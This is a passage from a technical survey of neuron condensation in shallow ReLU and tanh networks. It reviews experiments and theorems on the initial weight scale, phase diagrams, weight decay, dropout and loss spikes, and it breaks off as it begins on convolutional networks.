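For the linear target with d = 5, they also measured the absolute cosine similarity between each neuron and the least-squares solution. With 500 examples, when the network still fitted every label, 31 per cent of the neurons had a similarity above 0.9, compared with 91 per cent with 5,000 examples. The other 9 per cent grew late in training and fitted a few points, which lowered the training loss slightly below that of least squares but hardly affected the test loss.

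Between d = 5 and d = 10, d³ log d grows about elevenfold. The first threshold in the table grew fivefold and the second about 27-fold, so the experiments support a steep dependence on dimension but not this exact formula. The network trained on 80,000 examples in ten dimensions had only 110,000 weights, so it is a weaker example of a network with spare capacity than those in the d = 5 runs.

Dan Qiao and colleagues had explained such failures differently, proposing that the steps of gradient descent are too large to settle at a perfect fit. To test this, the researchers took a network trained on 8,000 examples and continued training it for four million steps while reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. The training loss stayed near 0.082, which suggests that the network had reached a stationary point and that large steps were not preventing a perfect fit.

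They also replaced ReLU with GELU, which is smooth. An infinitely wide GELU network should fit the data, but the network of 10,000 neurons already failed with 500 examples. The researchers suggest this is because GELU is almost linear near zero, where the weights start. Switching from SGD to Adam made little difference.

### Why a worse fit can predict better

A function that fits every noisy label exactly is wrong at each training input by the full amount of the noise. In a fixed dimension, new inputs tend to fall close to training inputs, so the function has some of the same error there. Additional training examples are noisy too, so the test error usually levels off above the best possible value or even grows. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) proposes a special initialisation that may avoid this harm.

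Least squares averages out the noise, so its expected error on new data exceeds the unavoidable noise by an amount of order d/n, about a thousandth of the noise variance when d = 5 and n = 5,000. A network that gets stuck near the least-squares solution therefore predicts better than one that fits every label, even without early stopping.

Leaving part of the data unfitted helps only if that part is noise. In the example with eight target neurons, the labels had no noise, and the two missing bumps were part of the function to be learned. This harm can't occur in the setting of the linear theorem, because the two directions that remain after alignment are exactly the ones needed for its target.

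### Larger weights, weight decay, biases and noise

Very wide networks with large initial weights avoid this failure because they train in the linear regime, where they can fit any labels, though they may predict poorly on new data. The researchers did not test this on the noisy linear problem because it would take an extremely wide network.

Weight decay, a penalty on the total squared weight, does not undo condensation either. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) studies data similar to those of Chistikov and colleagues, where one direction fits the labels but two directions fit them with smaller weights. When the initial weights are small and the penalty is weak, a network of any width m above one almost fits the data but keeps a single direction, so it misses the minimum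 of the penalised loss. This happens with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, the chance that at least one useful neuron survives.

In their experiment with 100 neurons and five-dimensional inputs, networks with large initial weights fitted the data after about a thousand passes, but their neurons stayed spread over all five dimensions. Weight decay reduced the number of dimensions only after about ten million passes. Large initial weights don't always lead to the minimum of the penalised loss. For data with orthogonal inputs, which unpenalised training can fit, the width must grow exponentially with the number of examples for the network to be likely to reach that minimum. With 20 positive and 20 negative targets, a network of 1,000 neurons has at most about a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching it, whatever the scale of its initial weights.

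The three-point example includes biases, through the appended 1, and starts them at random values. Starting them all at zero can cause a similar failure even with weights of ordinary size. If the input is a single number and the biases are zero, every input weight points at 0° or 180°, so the network starts with only two directions and all its kinks are at zero. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, proved that for many data distributions the kinks then never cross a training input. The network therefore fits one straight line to the negative inputs and another to the positive ones, even if the target is curved.

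In one example, with 300 data points and 16 neurons, no input lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and all kinks stayed within 0.2 of zero. The probability that training gets stuck tends to 1 as the width and the number of examples grow together at suitable rates. Steinwart earlier suggested scattering the initial kinks among the data points, which gives the neurons different directions from the start.

The randomness of SGD does not readily split a group of aligned neurons. If several neurons have exactly the same direction and the same ratio of input to output weight, a step on any one example changes all their output weights by the same factor and leaves their input weights parallel. SGD's random choice of example can't revive dead neurons either. Noise added separately to each neuron's weights, however, can push neurons back into empty sectors. Chizat and Bach cite a separate theorem showing that,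 in SGD with added noise, this mixing brings a wide network close to a global minimum.

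## Controlled experiments that vary the initial scale and the width

The proofs require very small initial weights, and the few explicit thresholds they give are mostly too small to use. Researchers can test ordinary values experimentally by training the same network on the same data several times, changing only the size of the initial weights or the number of neurons.

### One random draw at several scales

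For their five points, which lie at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and have heights 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, Maennel and colleagues drew random weights for 200 neurons once and multiplied all of them by a factor λ before training. Every run therefore started with the same directions, and only the lengths differed. They lowered λ from 0.8 to 0.2 in steps and then went further. From 0.1 downwards, the trained network joined the points with what looked like straight lines. Four neurons are enough to draw these lines:

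ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1).

Since λ is relative to the original draw, 0.1 does not carry over to other networks as a threshold. A test with two-dimensional inputs gave a similar result. When the targets at the corners of a square were 0, 1, 2 and 3 in clockwise order, the network learned a function that two neurons could compute.

Maennel and colleagues also followed the kinks during training. The kinks moved and lined up while the loss stayed roughly constant, before it fell. In a run with 50 neurons on five points and another with 100 neurons on ten points, the kinks gathered at training points, except those of neurons whose weights stayed very small.

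The correlation function G explains part of this. For the five points with alternating heights, G has three maxima, at 45°, 90° and 135°. Neurons at 45° and 135° have their kinks at −1 and 1, so early alignment alone puts both kinks on training points. A neuron at 90° has no kink and adds a constant. The group at 90° grows at a rate of 0.60 and the other two at 0.57, so all three begin to fit the data at about the same time. They can't complete the fit, because a sum of ReLU neurons with positive output weights is convex and the data have a peak at 0. The kink at 0 has to come from neurons with negative output weights. These shrink at first, since no target is negative, and can grow only after the network's predictions become too high at some of the points.

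In another run, Maennel and colleagues spread the training points evenly along a W-shaped function with five straight pieces. The kinks of the 50 neurons gathered at the function's turning points, which shows that kinks need not gather at training points. The network used nearly the fewest pieces possible, so the number of groups depended on the shape of the target and not on the number of examples.

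The experiments used plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and no regularisation. These settings were chosen on one simple example and not tuned afterwards. The paper states that the network "usually" gives the simple function but doesn't report how often. It also notes that training doesn't always reach zero loss, especially if the network is not much wider than it needs to be.

No experiment can reach the limit λ → 0, because the time before the loss falls grows without bound as λ shrinks. Maennel and colleagues imitated the limit with a greedy procedure that adds neurons one at a time. It tries each unused neuron for a few training steps, keeps the one that gives the lowest loss, trains all the chosen neurons for longer, and repeats until the loss is close to zero. On MNIST, the procedure stopped with far fewer active neurons than training images. It needed about as many neurons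 as ordinary training to classify every training image correctly, but when there were few training images, it was less accurate than ordinary training on new ones.

### How the right scale depends on width

An initial scale that is small for a hundred neurons may be large for a million, because more neurons add up to a larger output. Luo and colleagues worked out how the scale has to change with the width. They write the network as

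f(x) = (1/α) Σ a_k ReLU(w_k · x),

where the output weights start with standard deviation β₁, each entry of the input weights starts with standard deviation β₂, and α is a fixed divisor that some conventions include.

Their argument starts from the largest output that the initial weights could produce if all the neurons worked together. This capacity is about

C = mβ₁β₂/α.

Suppose the targets are of order one. If C is much larger than 1, the network can fit the data with a coordinated relative change of about 1/C in each weight, and the neurons barely change direction. If C is much smaller than 1, some weights have to grow before the network can fit the data.

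If the output weights start much smaller than the input weights, they can grow alone for a while. Training keeps a_k² − ‖w_k‖² constant, so the input weights change little until the output weights reach about the same size, β₂. By then the capacity has risen to about mβ₂²/α. If this is much larger than 1, the network fits the data before its input weights move far. The input weights therefore have to move far only if mβ₁β₂/α and mβ₂²/α are both much smaller than 1.

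Luo and colleagues express the two conditions with exponents. Let

β₁β₂/α ≈ m^(−γ) and β₁/β₂ ≈ m^(−γ′),

or, exactly, let γ and γ′ be the limits of −log(β₁β₂/α)/log m and −log(β₁/β₂)/log m as the width goes to infinity. The first capacity is then m^(1−γ) and the second is m^(1−γ+γ′). This gives a map with γ on one axis and γ′ on the other:

- The linear regime is the region where γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1.
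- The condensed regime is the region where γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1.
- The critical regime is the boundary, which follows γ = 1 while γ′ is at most zero and γ′ = γ − 1 after that.

Two exponents are enough because the training equations depend on the three scales only through two ratios, β₁β₂/α and β₁/β₂, when each weight is measured in units of its initial size and time in units of α.

The map shows that a tiny initial output does not guarantee condensation. For example, with α = 1, input weights of order one and output weights of order 1/m², γ and γ′ are both 2 and the network is in the linear regime. The output weights grow, and the input weights act as fixed random features.

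### Where the common initialisations lie

The He and Xavier schemes are two of the best known in practice. The He scheme gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, and the Xavier scheme divides 2 by the number of inputs plus the number of outputs of the layer. Theorists often use weights of order one and divide the sum over neurons by √m or by m. Dividing by √m makes a very wide network behave like a fixed-feature model, the neural tangent kernel, while dividing by m gives mean-field dynamics, in which the neurons keep moving however wide the network is. For a network with d inputs and one output, the exponents are as follows.

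| Initialisation | α | β₁ | β₂ | γ | γ′ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 1 | √(2/m) | √(2/d) | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear |
| Xavier | 1 | √(2/(m + 1)) | √(2/(m + d)) | 1 | 0 | critical |
| Neural tangent kernel | √m | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | linear |
| Mean-field | m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | critical |

The Xavier and mean-field schemes both lie at the corner of the boundary. None of the four schemes lies inside the condensed regime, so experimenters studying condensation have to choose smaller initial weights.

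The exponents describe a family of networks of growing width and are only a rough guide to a single network. At a width of 1,000, doubling the output weights lowers the γ calculated from the initial weights by 0.1. This is enough to move a network near the boundary across it, although a constant factor makes no difference in the infinite-width limit.

Widening a network while keeping the same standard deviation also changes its position. If α = 1 and all the weights have a standard deviation of 0.005, the capacity is 0.0025 with 100 neurons and 1 with 40,000. Xu, Zhang and Zhou therefore recommend keeping the exponent fixed when a network grows, and would like software libraries to offer it as a setting alongside the learning rate. In their proposal, each weight has a standard deviation of m^(−s), where s is the exponent. If both layers of a two-layer network use the same s and α = 1, then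 γ = 2s and γ′ = 0, and the condensed regime begins at s = 1/2.

### From four points to a million neurons

Luo and colleagues first compared the regimes by training networks with 1,000 neurons on four data points. In the linear regime, the neurons' final weight directions stayed close to their initial ones. In the condensed regime, the weights of the active neurons clustered around a few directions, which appeared as columns on the plot of amplitude against angle.

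The regimes also differ in how the network fills the gaps between training points. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) analyses this for networks with a single input number. In what the paper calls the kernel regime, only the output weights change appreciably, and training favours functions with little curvature. For suitable initial distributions, the result is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. In the adaptive regime, the kinks gather at training points and the network joins the points with straight lines, as in the runs of Maennel and colleagues. The paper finds that each neuron's local behaviour depends on its constant a² − ‖w‖². A strongly negative value, meaning an input weight much larger in size than the output weight, gives the kernel behaviour. This agrees with the map, where raising γ′ leads towards the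 linear regime.

To test the boundary, Luo and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of γ and γ′, at widths from 1,000 to 40,000. For each pair of γ and γ′, they measured how far the input weights moved relative to their initial size and fitted this relative movement to a power of the width, m^S. As the network widens, the relative movement shrinks to zero if S is negative and grows without limit if S is positive. S changed sign close to the predicted boundary.

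According to the capacity argument with γ′ = 0, the relative movement should scale as m^(γ−1) when γ is between 1/2 and 1, and as m^((γ−1)/2) when γ is above 1. Increasing the width from 1,000 to 40,000 neurons should therefore divide the movement by about 6 at γ = 0.5 and multiply it by about 2.5 at γ = 1.5. At γ = 1.1 the increase is only about 20 per cent, so the scan can locate the boundary but can't show how abruptly the behaviour changes there in the infinite-width limit.

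How much the weights move does not show which directions they end up in, so Luo and colleagues also plotted the directions, for widths up to a million. In the condensed regime, the active neurons were concentrated at several separate directions. Very wide networks are useful here because the groups should tighten as width grows. By the estimate given earlier for tanh, the typical angle between a neuron and its group is about β√m radians when all the weights start at size β. At γ = 1.5 and γ′ = 0, this is about 10° for 1,000 neurons and 2° for a million. At γ = 1, the angle does not shrink as width grows.

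They repeated both tests on MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels. The measurements of movement carry over directly, because the ratio means the same thing in any number of dimensions. Directions are harder to show, because each one has 785 entries with the bias included and has to be projected onto a fixed vector to fit on a single axis. Neurons with different directions can have the same projection. Random directions in so many dimensions also nearly all lie within a few degrees of a right angle to any fixed vector, so even an untrained network shows a narrow column. Several columns away from that position are informative, but they are weaker evidence than the same pattern for a single input number.

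### What the theorems on the phase diagram prove

Luo and colleagues supported the map with two theorems about the relative movement of the input weights, which they define by treating all the input weights as one vector and dividing the distance it has moved by its initial length. In the linear regime, the maximum of this ratio over training tends to zero as the width goes to infinity, with high probability over the initial weights, and the loss decays exponentially. In the condensed regime, the maximum tends to infinity.

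The second theorem assumes that training succeeds in bringing the loss down. A short calculation shows why some assumption of this kind helps. Let W be the joint length of all the input weights and A the joint length of all the output weights, with initial values W₀ and A₀. For inputs of length about 1, the network's output is at most AW/α. Training keeps A² − W² constant, so if W never exceeds K times W₀, A never exceeds A₀ + KW₀. The output is then at most

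(K W₀A₀ + K² W₀²)/α,

which is of order K mβ₁β₂/α + K² mβ₂²/α. In the condensed regime, both terms go to zero for any fixed K. A network whose output becomes as large as the targets must therefore have increased W by more than any fixed factor. A network that stayed near zero for ever would escape this conclusion, and the assumption excludes that case. Luo and colleagues also identify a part of the condensed regime in which they can do without the assumption.

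This calculation doesn't require a perfect fit, so it also applies to the three-point networks of Boursier and Flammarion, whose output reaches the size of the targets even though training stops at the least-squares line.

Neither theorem proves condensation. If one neuron out of 10,000 grew a thousandfold and the rest stayed fixed, the relative movement would be about 10, but no two neurons would have come closer together. The relative movement could also be large if every neuron grew along its own direction. The name "condensed regime" is therefore based on a theorem about distance and experiments about direction. In their abstract, Luo and colleagues likewise present the condensation itself as an experimental finding, and they left its mechanism as an open question.

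In the linear regime, the theorem limits how much the directions of the input weights can change. If the relative movement is 0.01, at most about 1 per cent of the neurons can have moved by a tenth of the typical initial length or more. Nearly all the directions must therefore remain scattered, except those of neurons whose input weight vectors were unusually short at the start. The output weights can still change a lot, as they do in the example with γ = γ′ = 2. The network stays close to a linear model in that example because its output is linear in the output weights and the input weights barely move.

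Later work by overlapping teams extends the phase diagram. Chen and colleagues study smooth activation functions. *Empirical Phase Diagram for Three-layer Neural Networks with Infinite Width* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments to draw a similar diagram for ReLU networks with a second hidden layer.

### More groups as training goes on

The runs in the overview by Xu, Zhang and Zhou start much further inside the condensed regime. One of them trains a ReLU network with 100 neurons on evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The target is

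−ReLU(x) + ReLU(2(x + 0.3)) − ReLU(1.5(x − 0.4)) + ReLU(0.5(x − 0.8)),

which is zero up to −0.3, rises to a peak at 0.4, falls until 0.8 and then stays level. The initial weights have a standard deviation of 1/m², or 0.0001, so γ is 4 and the capacity is one millionth.

The neurons gathered in a few directions early on, and the number of directions increased as training continued. The theory of early alignment predicts an even simpler start, in which all the live neurons with positive output weights turn towards a single maximum of G, at about 66°. G has only one maximum because no target is negative and no two inputs have a negative dot product. The network's output would then be a straight line over the whole range of the data. Fitting the target requires kinks at four places, so other groups of neurons have to form afterwards.

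The three-point networks got stuck on the same kind of data. Here, however, the initial weights are independent, and about 71 per cent of neurons violate that theorem's condition on the balance between the two layers, which may leave neurons available in other directions. The number of groups grew in a similar way in Boursier and Flammarion's test with eight target neurons.

Xu, Zhang and Zhou connect the rising number of groups to another team's finding that the effective rank, a measure of how many neurons have linearly independent outputs, rises in steps during training. They say the number of groups typically rises monotonically, a claim that depends on the rules for counting groups. The plots of this run show the general increase without such rules, but they can't rule out brief mergers between groups.

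In another of their experiments, they trained tanh networks with 1,000 neurons on the function tanh(x) between −15 and 15, and compared the neurons' final directions for several initial standard deviations. The neurons ended up in two opposite directions, and they gathered more tightly when the initial weights were smaller. A single tanh neuron can reproduce this target exactly, so the network only needs directions along one line. The experiment therefore shows that the initial scale affects how tight a group becomes, but it gives little evidence about how the scale affects the number of groups on a harder target.

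They also varied the width, using the target with four kinks. At each width they trained 50 networks for 100,000 passes through the data and recorded how long the networks spent at each loss level. Networks of different widths lingered at similar levels, as one would expect if wide networks pass near copies of the critical points of narrower ones. The wider networks spent more time at low losses, which suggests that they leave saddles more easily.

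The experiment changed the initial scale along with the width. The initial standard deviation was 1/m² at every width m, so a network ten times as wide started with weights a hundred times smaller and a capacity a thousand times smaller. Smaller weights lengthen the plateaus, so this difference probably reduced the wider networks' advantage, which might have been larger at equal capacity.

### The cost in training time

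Xu, Lin and colleagues trained a network with 200 neurons on four data points, using initial weights with a standard deviation of either about 0.12 or about 0.005. The network with the larger initial weights reached a low training loss within a few hundred steps, and the one with the smaller initial weights took longer. Without weight decay, only the network with the smaller initial weights condensed.

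For ReLU and tanh, the wait should grow only logarithmically as the initial scale shrinks. Tinaz and colleagues proved such a bound for ordinary gradient descent with two neurons and a linear target. For a target of length 1, their bound on the number of steps before fast convergence is proportional to log(1/σ)/η, where σ is the initial scale and η is the step size. The theorem also limits η to at most a constant multiple of 1/log(1/σ). Reducing σ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ therefore doubles the bound if η stays the same and quadruples it if η is set to the theorem's limit. In their small-scale experiments, they multiplied a standard Xavier initialisation by 10⁻⁸ and kept the step size at 0.1.

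In addition to this wait, each new group can add another plateau, and a target with many features may need many groups. With multiplicity 2, the wait also grows much faster as the initial weights shrink. Xu, Zhang and Zhou acknowledge that small initialisation in the condensed regime can slow convergence considerably and raise the cost of training, which is one reason they are interested in other ways to produce condensation.

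The delay also complicates comparisons between scales. After the same number of steps, a network with smaller initial weights is at an earlier stage of training, when networks tend to have fewer groups. If all runs stop after a fixed number of steps, the network with the smallest initial weights may look the most condensed partly because it has learned the least. Comparing networks at the same training loss, or after all have converged, avoids this problem. Maennel and colleagues trained their rescaled networks to convergence, and the tanh comparison also used the end of training.

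### Few tasks and overlapping research teams

Most of these experiments use a one-dimensional input and train on either four to ten points or a simple curve. These tasks make it possible to see every neuron, but they also restrict how neurons can move. With a one-dimensional input, all the directions lie on a circle, so a neuron can avoid a region of directions only by going round the other way. MNIST is the only real data set used, and there is no known set of directions that a condensed network should find for its images.

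Repeated runs are also rare. One exception is the experiment in the overview, with 50 runs at each width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) also repeated their runs in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They trained networks with 50 neurons to imitate a network with three, using 1,000 examples and averaging over ten runs at each scale. They paired the initial neurons so that the output started at zero at every scale, which rules out a large initial output as the cause of the difference they found between scales. When they varied the width instead, dividing the output by √m led to lazy training and dividing it by m did not, which matches where the two conventions lie on the map. Their averages support the contrast between the regimes, but they mainly measured error on new data and did not count groups of neurons.

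The evidence for this contrast comes from independent teams at Google (Maennel and colleagues), New York University (Williams and colleagues) and the University of Southern California (Tinaz and colleagues). Tinaz and colleagues give a counterexample at an ordinary initial scale, where a four-neuron network learned its target without aligning. They report the same behaviour for other random seeds.

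The evidence for the detailed phase diagram is less independent, because Zhi-Qin John Xu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-wrote the papers covering the original diagram, its extensions to smooth activations and three-layer networks, the tests of multiplicity, the comparison of initialisations with 200 neurons and the overview. The scans over γ and γ′ and the direction plots for very wide networks come from the same group of collaborators. Luo and colleagues published their code with the journal version of the phase diagram, so other teams can repeat the scans with new data and different criteria for counting a neuron as active.

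## Experiments that produce condensation without small initial weights

Small initial weights are sufficient for condensation in the settings of the proofs, but they are not necessary. This matters because small initial weights slow training down. Researchers have started networks in the linear regime, where ordinary gradient descent leaves the neurons scattered, and produced condensation by adding weight decay, adding dropout or using a large learning rate.

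### Weight decay: a fast fit and slow condensation

Xu, Lin and colleagues studied weight decay with the network of 200 ReLU neurons described earlier, starting from the larger of its two initial scales. The four training points lie at x = −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the target function has kinks at −1/3 and 1/3. The initial capacity is about 2.9, more than 20 times the largest target value, so the network starts in the linear regime. They trained it for 80,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, minimising the mean squared error plus κ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, with κ = 0.001.

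The error on the four points reached its minimum at step 447, when the neurons still pointed in widely scattered directions. The amplitudes then shrank and levelled off near step 16,000, by which time the directions were less scattered but still dispersed. By step 80,000 the live neurons had formed tight groups, two of which dominated.

The test error, measured at 10,000 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, also fell long after the network had fitted the training points. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The test was easy because the target's kinks lie on two of the four training points, so joining the points with straight lines reproduces the target. Weight decay also shrank the amplitudes before the groups formed, so the change in directions may not explain all of the improvement.

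### Why the neurons keep turning

Weight decay shrinks each neuron's input weight vector without changing its direction, so it affects directions only through the training errors. Without decay, these errors vanish once the network fits the data, and the weight vectors stop turning. Decay keeps pulling the predictions towards zero while the gradient corrects them, and the two effects balance at a small error that never disappears.

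Take a single training point with target y, and let h be the sum of the squared derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights. The gradient reduces the error at the rate 2h, and decay shrinks the prediction at the rate 2κ. They balance when the prediction falls short of the target by

κy/(h + κ).

In a ReLU network, h is proportional to the square of the weights, so it falls as weight decay shrinks them. The shortfall is about 0.1 per cent of the target when h is 1 and about 1 per cent when h has fallen to 0.1. The correlation function G is then about ten times as large, and the neurons turn towards its extrema about ten times as fast. The same attraction acts under small initialisation, but the errors there are as large as the targets while the neurons condense.

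Decay also makes a² − ‖w‖² shrink like e^(−2κt), where without decay it would stay constant, so the surviving neurons become nearly balanced. The amplitude A of a balanced neuron with positive output weight and direction u obeys

dA/dt = 2A(2G(u) − κ).

A neuron grows where G is above κ/2 and shrinks where G is below it, so the amplitudes level off when the maxima of G that hold neurons are about κ/2. Near such a maximum, the angle between two neurons shrinks at a rate of about κ. With these settings, the angle falls by a factor of e every 10,000 steps, or about 600-fold between steps 16,000 and 80,000. Weight decay ten times weaker would make this stage ten times longer, whereas making small initial weights ten times smaller only adds a fixed amount to the wait for a ReLU network. In the experiment of Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, weight decay also changed the neurons' directions long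 after the network had fitted the data.

### What the theorems on weight decay assume

Xu, Lin and colleagues prove that the first stage occurs for gradient flow in the infinite-width limit. The errors approach their balanced values so quickly that the network's response to training (h in the example) changes by only a small fraction. They also prove that, for n points and given errors, G has between 1 and 4n strict local extrema, provided D is non-zero in every sector with active inputs.

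The theorems about the later stages need stronger assumptions, which the researchers say the experiments motivated. The theorem on the growth of G assumes that no neuron crosses a sector boundary, and that G and its slope are small compared with κ at every live neuron. The condensation theorem assumes a group of exactly balanced neurons in the same sector, all close to a slowly moving maximum of G. Under these assumptions, the group's angular diameter shrinks exponentially to zero.

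No theorem shows how scattered neurons reach that starting position. In the experiment, the extrema of G moved during the second stage, so the early theorem does not simply extend to the later one. Xu, Lin and colleagues write that their main contribution is the connection between weight decay and directions, not the proofs.

### A direct comparison with small initialisation

When Xu, Lin and colleagues trained networks on these four points without decay, the weights condensed only if they started small. The resulting network had two dominant groups, like the one trained with decay.

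The two condensed networks differed in their low-amplitude neurons. With decay, every live neuron joined a tight group, and one low-amplitude group formed near 90°, where a neuron adds only a constant. With small initial weights, some live low-amplitude neurons stayed dispersed. The error that remains under decay probably explains this difference. Without decay, neurons outside a group stop turning once the network fits the data, whereas decay keeps them moving.

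Dead neurons also keep their directions under weight decay, but their amplitudes shrink like e^(−2κt), to about a ten-millionth of their initial size by step 80,000. This reduces any output they produce outside the range of the training inputs.

Weight decay doesn't necessarily lead to the narrowest possible network. Xu, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on three targets with three kinks each. The networks again fitted the targets quickly, and their neurons then formed narrow groups. However, the trained networks had more directions than the targets, and the penalty visibly biased their outputs. The theory doesn't guarantee that the groups settle on the target's directions.

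### Dropout

Dropout is a common training method that, at each step, keeps each neuron with probability p and switches off the rest. It divides the kept neurons' outputs by p so that the average output stays the same. In *Implicit regularization of dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) used dropout with p = 0.9 to train tanh networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on the target tanh(x − 6) + tanh(x + 6). Their initial weights had a standard deviation of about 0.5, which gives a capacity of about 250.

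The networks fitted the data whether or not they were trained with dropout. Without dropout, the weights stayed near their initial values and the output oscillated between the training points. With dropout, the output was smoother and the neurons with appreciable amplitude clustered in several directions. ReLU networks behaved similarly.

A test with ten inputs gave a clearer result. The target was a single tanh neuron, and the network had 100 neurons and 30 training examples. When dropout removed half the neurons at each step, the neurons ended up in two orientations. Without dropout, they did not condense.

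Dropout can also condense a network that has already fitted its data. Zhang and Xu trained a network without dropout for 200,000 steps, until the loss was small, and then switched dropout on. The network moved from its first solution to a condensed one. By contrast, SGD with two examples per step produced no significant condensation, so random noise in training is not enough. One relevant difference is that SGD's noise vanishes once the network fits every example exactly, whereas dropout still disturbs the output.

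Zhang and Xu explain the effect by averaging the loss over the random choices. For a squared loss with dropout on the last hidden layer, the average is the ordinary loss plus the penalty

((1 − p)/(2pn)) Σ_i Σ_k (a_k σ(w_k · x_i))².

The penalty applies to each neuron's contribution to each prediction. If two neurons contribute 3 and −2, their total is 1 and the penalty is proportional to 13. If each contributes 0.5, the total is the same but the penalty is proportional to 0.5. More generally, when the combined outputs of two neurons on the training set are fixed, the penalty is smallest if their individual outputs are identical. For two ReLU neurons active on the same two distinct inputs, this means that they share a direction. Xu, Zhang and Zhou explain this more intuitively, saying that the remaining neurons have to compensate for the missing ones and so come to perform similar functions.

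Zhang and Xu prove a related result for ReLU networks with one-dimensional input and an added linear term. Suppose the network fits every training point, but two neurons whose input weights have the same sign have kinks at different places between the same two neighbouring points, away from the ends of the data. Then a tiny change to the weights can lower the penalty while still fitting every point. The same holds if the function switches between bending upwards and downwards more often than the data require. The theorem rules out many scattered solutions as minima of the penalty, but it doesn't prove that training reaches a condensed one.

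Zhang and Xu note that dropout does not cause condensation when the training set has only one point. Neurons in many directions can make the same contribution at a single point, so the penalty does not favour any one direction.

Dropout also lowered the test error. Zhang and Xu trained a network of 1,000 tanh neurons to imitate a network of two neurons, which has six parameters. Averaged over ten random starts, the network with dropout predicted well once it had more than six training examples, while the network without dropout predicted badly. When trained on 1,000 MNIST images, networks with dropout classified over 88 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary training. Replacing dropout with the penalty gave almost the same accuracy. This supports the idea that the penalty causes the improvement, but the MNIST test did not measure whether the neurons had condensed.

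Zhang and Xu also found that dropout with ordinary initial weights reached a low loss sooner than gradient descent with small initial weights, according to Xu, Zhang and Zhou. They therefore present dropout as a way to get condensation without the slow start to training that comes with small initial weights.

### Loss spikes at large learning rates

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss followed by a rapid fall. Spikes occur when the learning rate η is too large for the curvature of the loss. If the loss were a parabola with curvature h, each step would multiply the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance grows when h exceeds 2/η, which is 40 for a learning rate of 0.05. In a neural network, the growing oscillation can carry the weights into a flatter region, where training becomes stable again.

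*Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* describes pairs of runs that started from identical weights in the linear regime and differed only in learning rate. One pair used 500 ReLU neurons and another used tanh neurons. At the smaller learning rate, the loss didn't spike, the weights stayed closer to their initial values, and the output oscillated more between the training points. At the larger rate, the loss spiked and the neurons with appreciable amplitude tended to gather in a few directions. Every step used all the training data, so SGD noise can't have caused this.

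The evidence that the spikes themselves cause condensation is weaker. The researchers measured the spread of the neurons' angles around their average, weighted by the length of the input weights. In one comparison, the loss spiked at a learning rate of 0.05 but not at 0.03, yet in both runs the spread and the largest curvature fell together early in training. Across a range of learning rates, runs with higher rates ended with lower values of both. A large learning rate might therefore promote condensation by limiting the curvature, with the spike as a side effect. The researchers suggest that curvature may be the link but leave the cause open.

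Their measure of spread is also poor at detecting condensation into several groups. It gives 0.62 for two perfectly tight groups of equal weight that lie 90° apart, compared with 0.82 for neurons scattered evenly over all the angles it distinguishes. It also treats opposite directions as the same, which suits tanh but not ReLU. The plots of individual neurons are better evidence of condensation than the fall in spread.

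The researchers don't report test errors for these pairs of runs, only smoother outputs. A separate experiment suggests that low curvature alone doesn't explain good prediction. They trained a 500-neuron tanh network that predicted poorly, then continued training it on the test points. Most of the improvement in test loss came from changes along directions in which the loss was nearly flat, and little came from changes along the most sharply curved directions.

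### What the other methods imply for small initial weights

| Method | When neurons gather | Which neurons gather | What drives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small initial weights | before the loss falls, with more groups later | most live neurons, though some of low amplitude may stay dispersed | the initial errors, which are as large as the targets |
| Weight decay | long after the network fits the data | all live neurons in the main experiment | the small error that decay sustains |
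| Dropout | during training, or after an ordinary fit | neurons with appreciable amplitude | a penalty on each neuron's contribution |
| Large learning rate | mostly early in training | neurons with appreciable amplitude | unknown, possibly a limit on curvature |

Small initial weights can improve generalisation through condensation only if they cause condensation and condensation improves prediction. The experiments with large initial weights test the second condition without changing the initial scale. The condensed networks had smoother outputs than the scattered ones, and lower test error where the researchers measured it, which is consistent with condensation improving prediction.

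However, each method also changed something besides the neurons' directions. Weight decay shrinks the weights, dropout discourages neurons from cancelling one another, and a large learning rate limits the curvature. Weight decay and dropout could each make the output smoother even if the neurons stayed scattered, and none of the experiments varied condensation while holding these other effects fixed. The targets in the main experiments also needed only one or two neurons, which favours condensed networks. On the target with eight neurons, the network with small initial weights condensed but missed part of the function. Zhi-Qin John Xu co-wrote all three studies, so independent replications would strengthen the evidence.

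These results also complicate experiments that compare small and large initial weights. If the runs use weight decay, dropout or a large learning rate, the network with large initial weights may condense too. A difference in test error between the two networks is then weak evidence about condensation unless the researchers also measure the neurons' directions.

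## Observations in convolutional networks and transformers

Researchers can draw a cosine-similarity heatmap for any layer whose neurons have weight vectors, and so look for condensation in networks much larger than those in the proofs. If two runs differ only in initial scale and blocks appear in the heatmap only at the smaller scale, the scale caused them. Blocks in a single trained model show that its neurons share directions, but they may result from weight decay, the data or some other part of training. Some studies instead measure the rank of a weight matrix, which can be low even if the neurons don't form groups.

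### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. At each position, a kernel multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. Each kernel corresponds to the input weight of one neuron.

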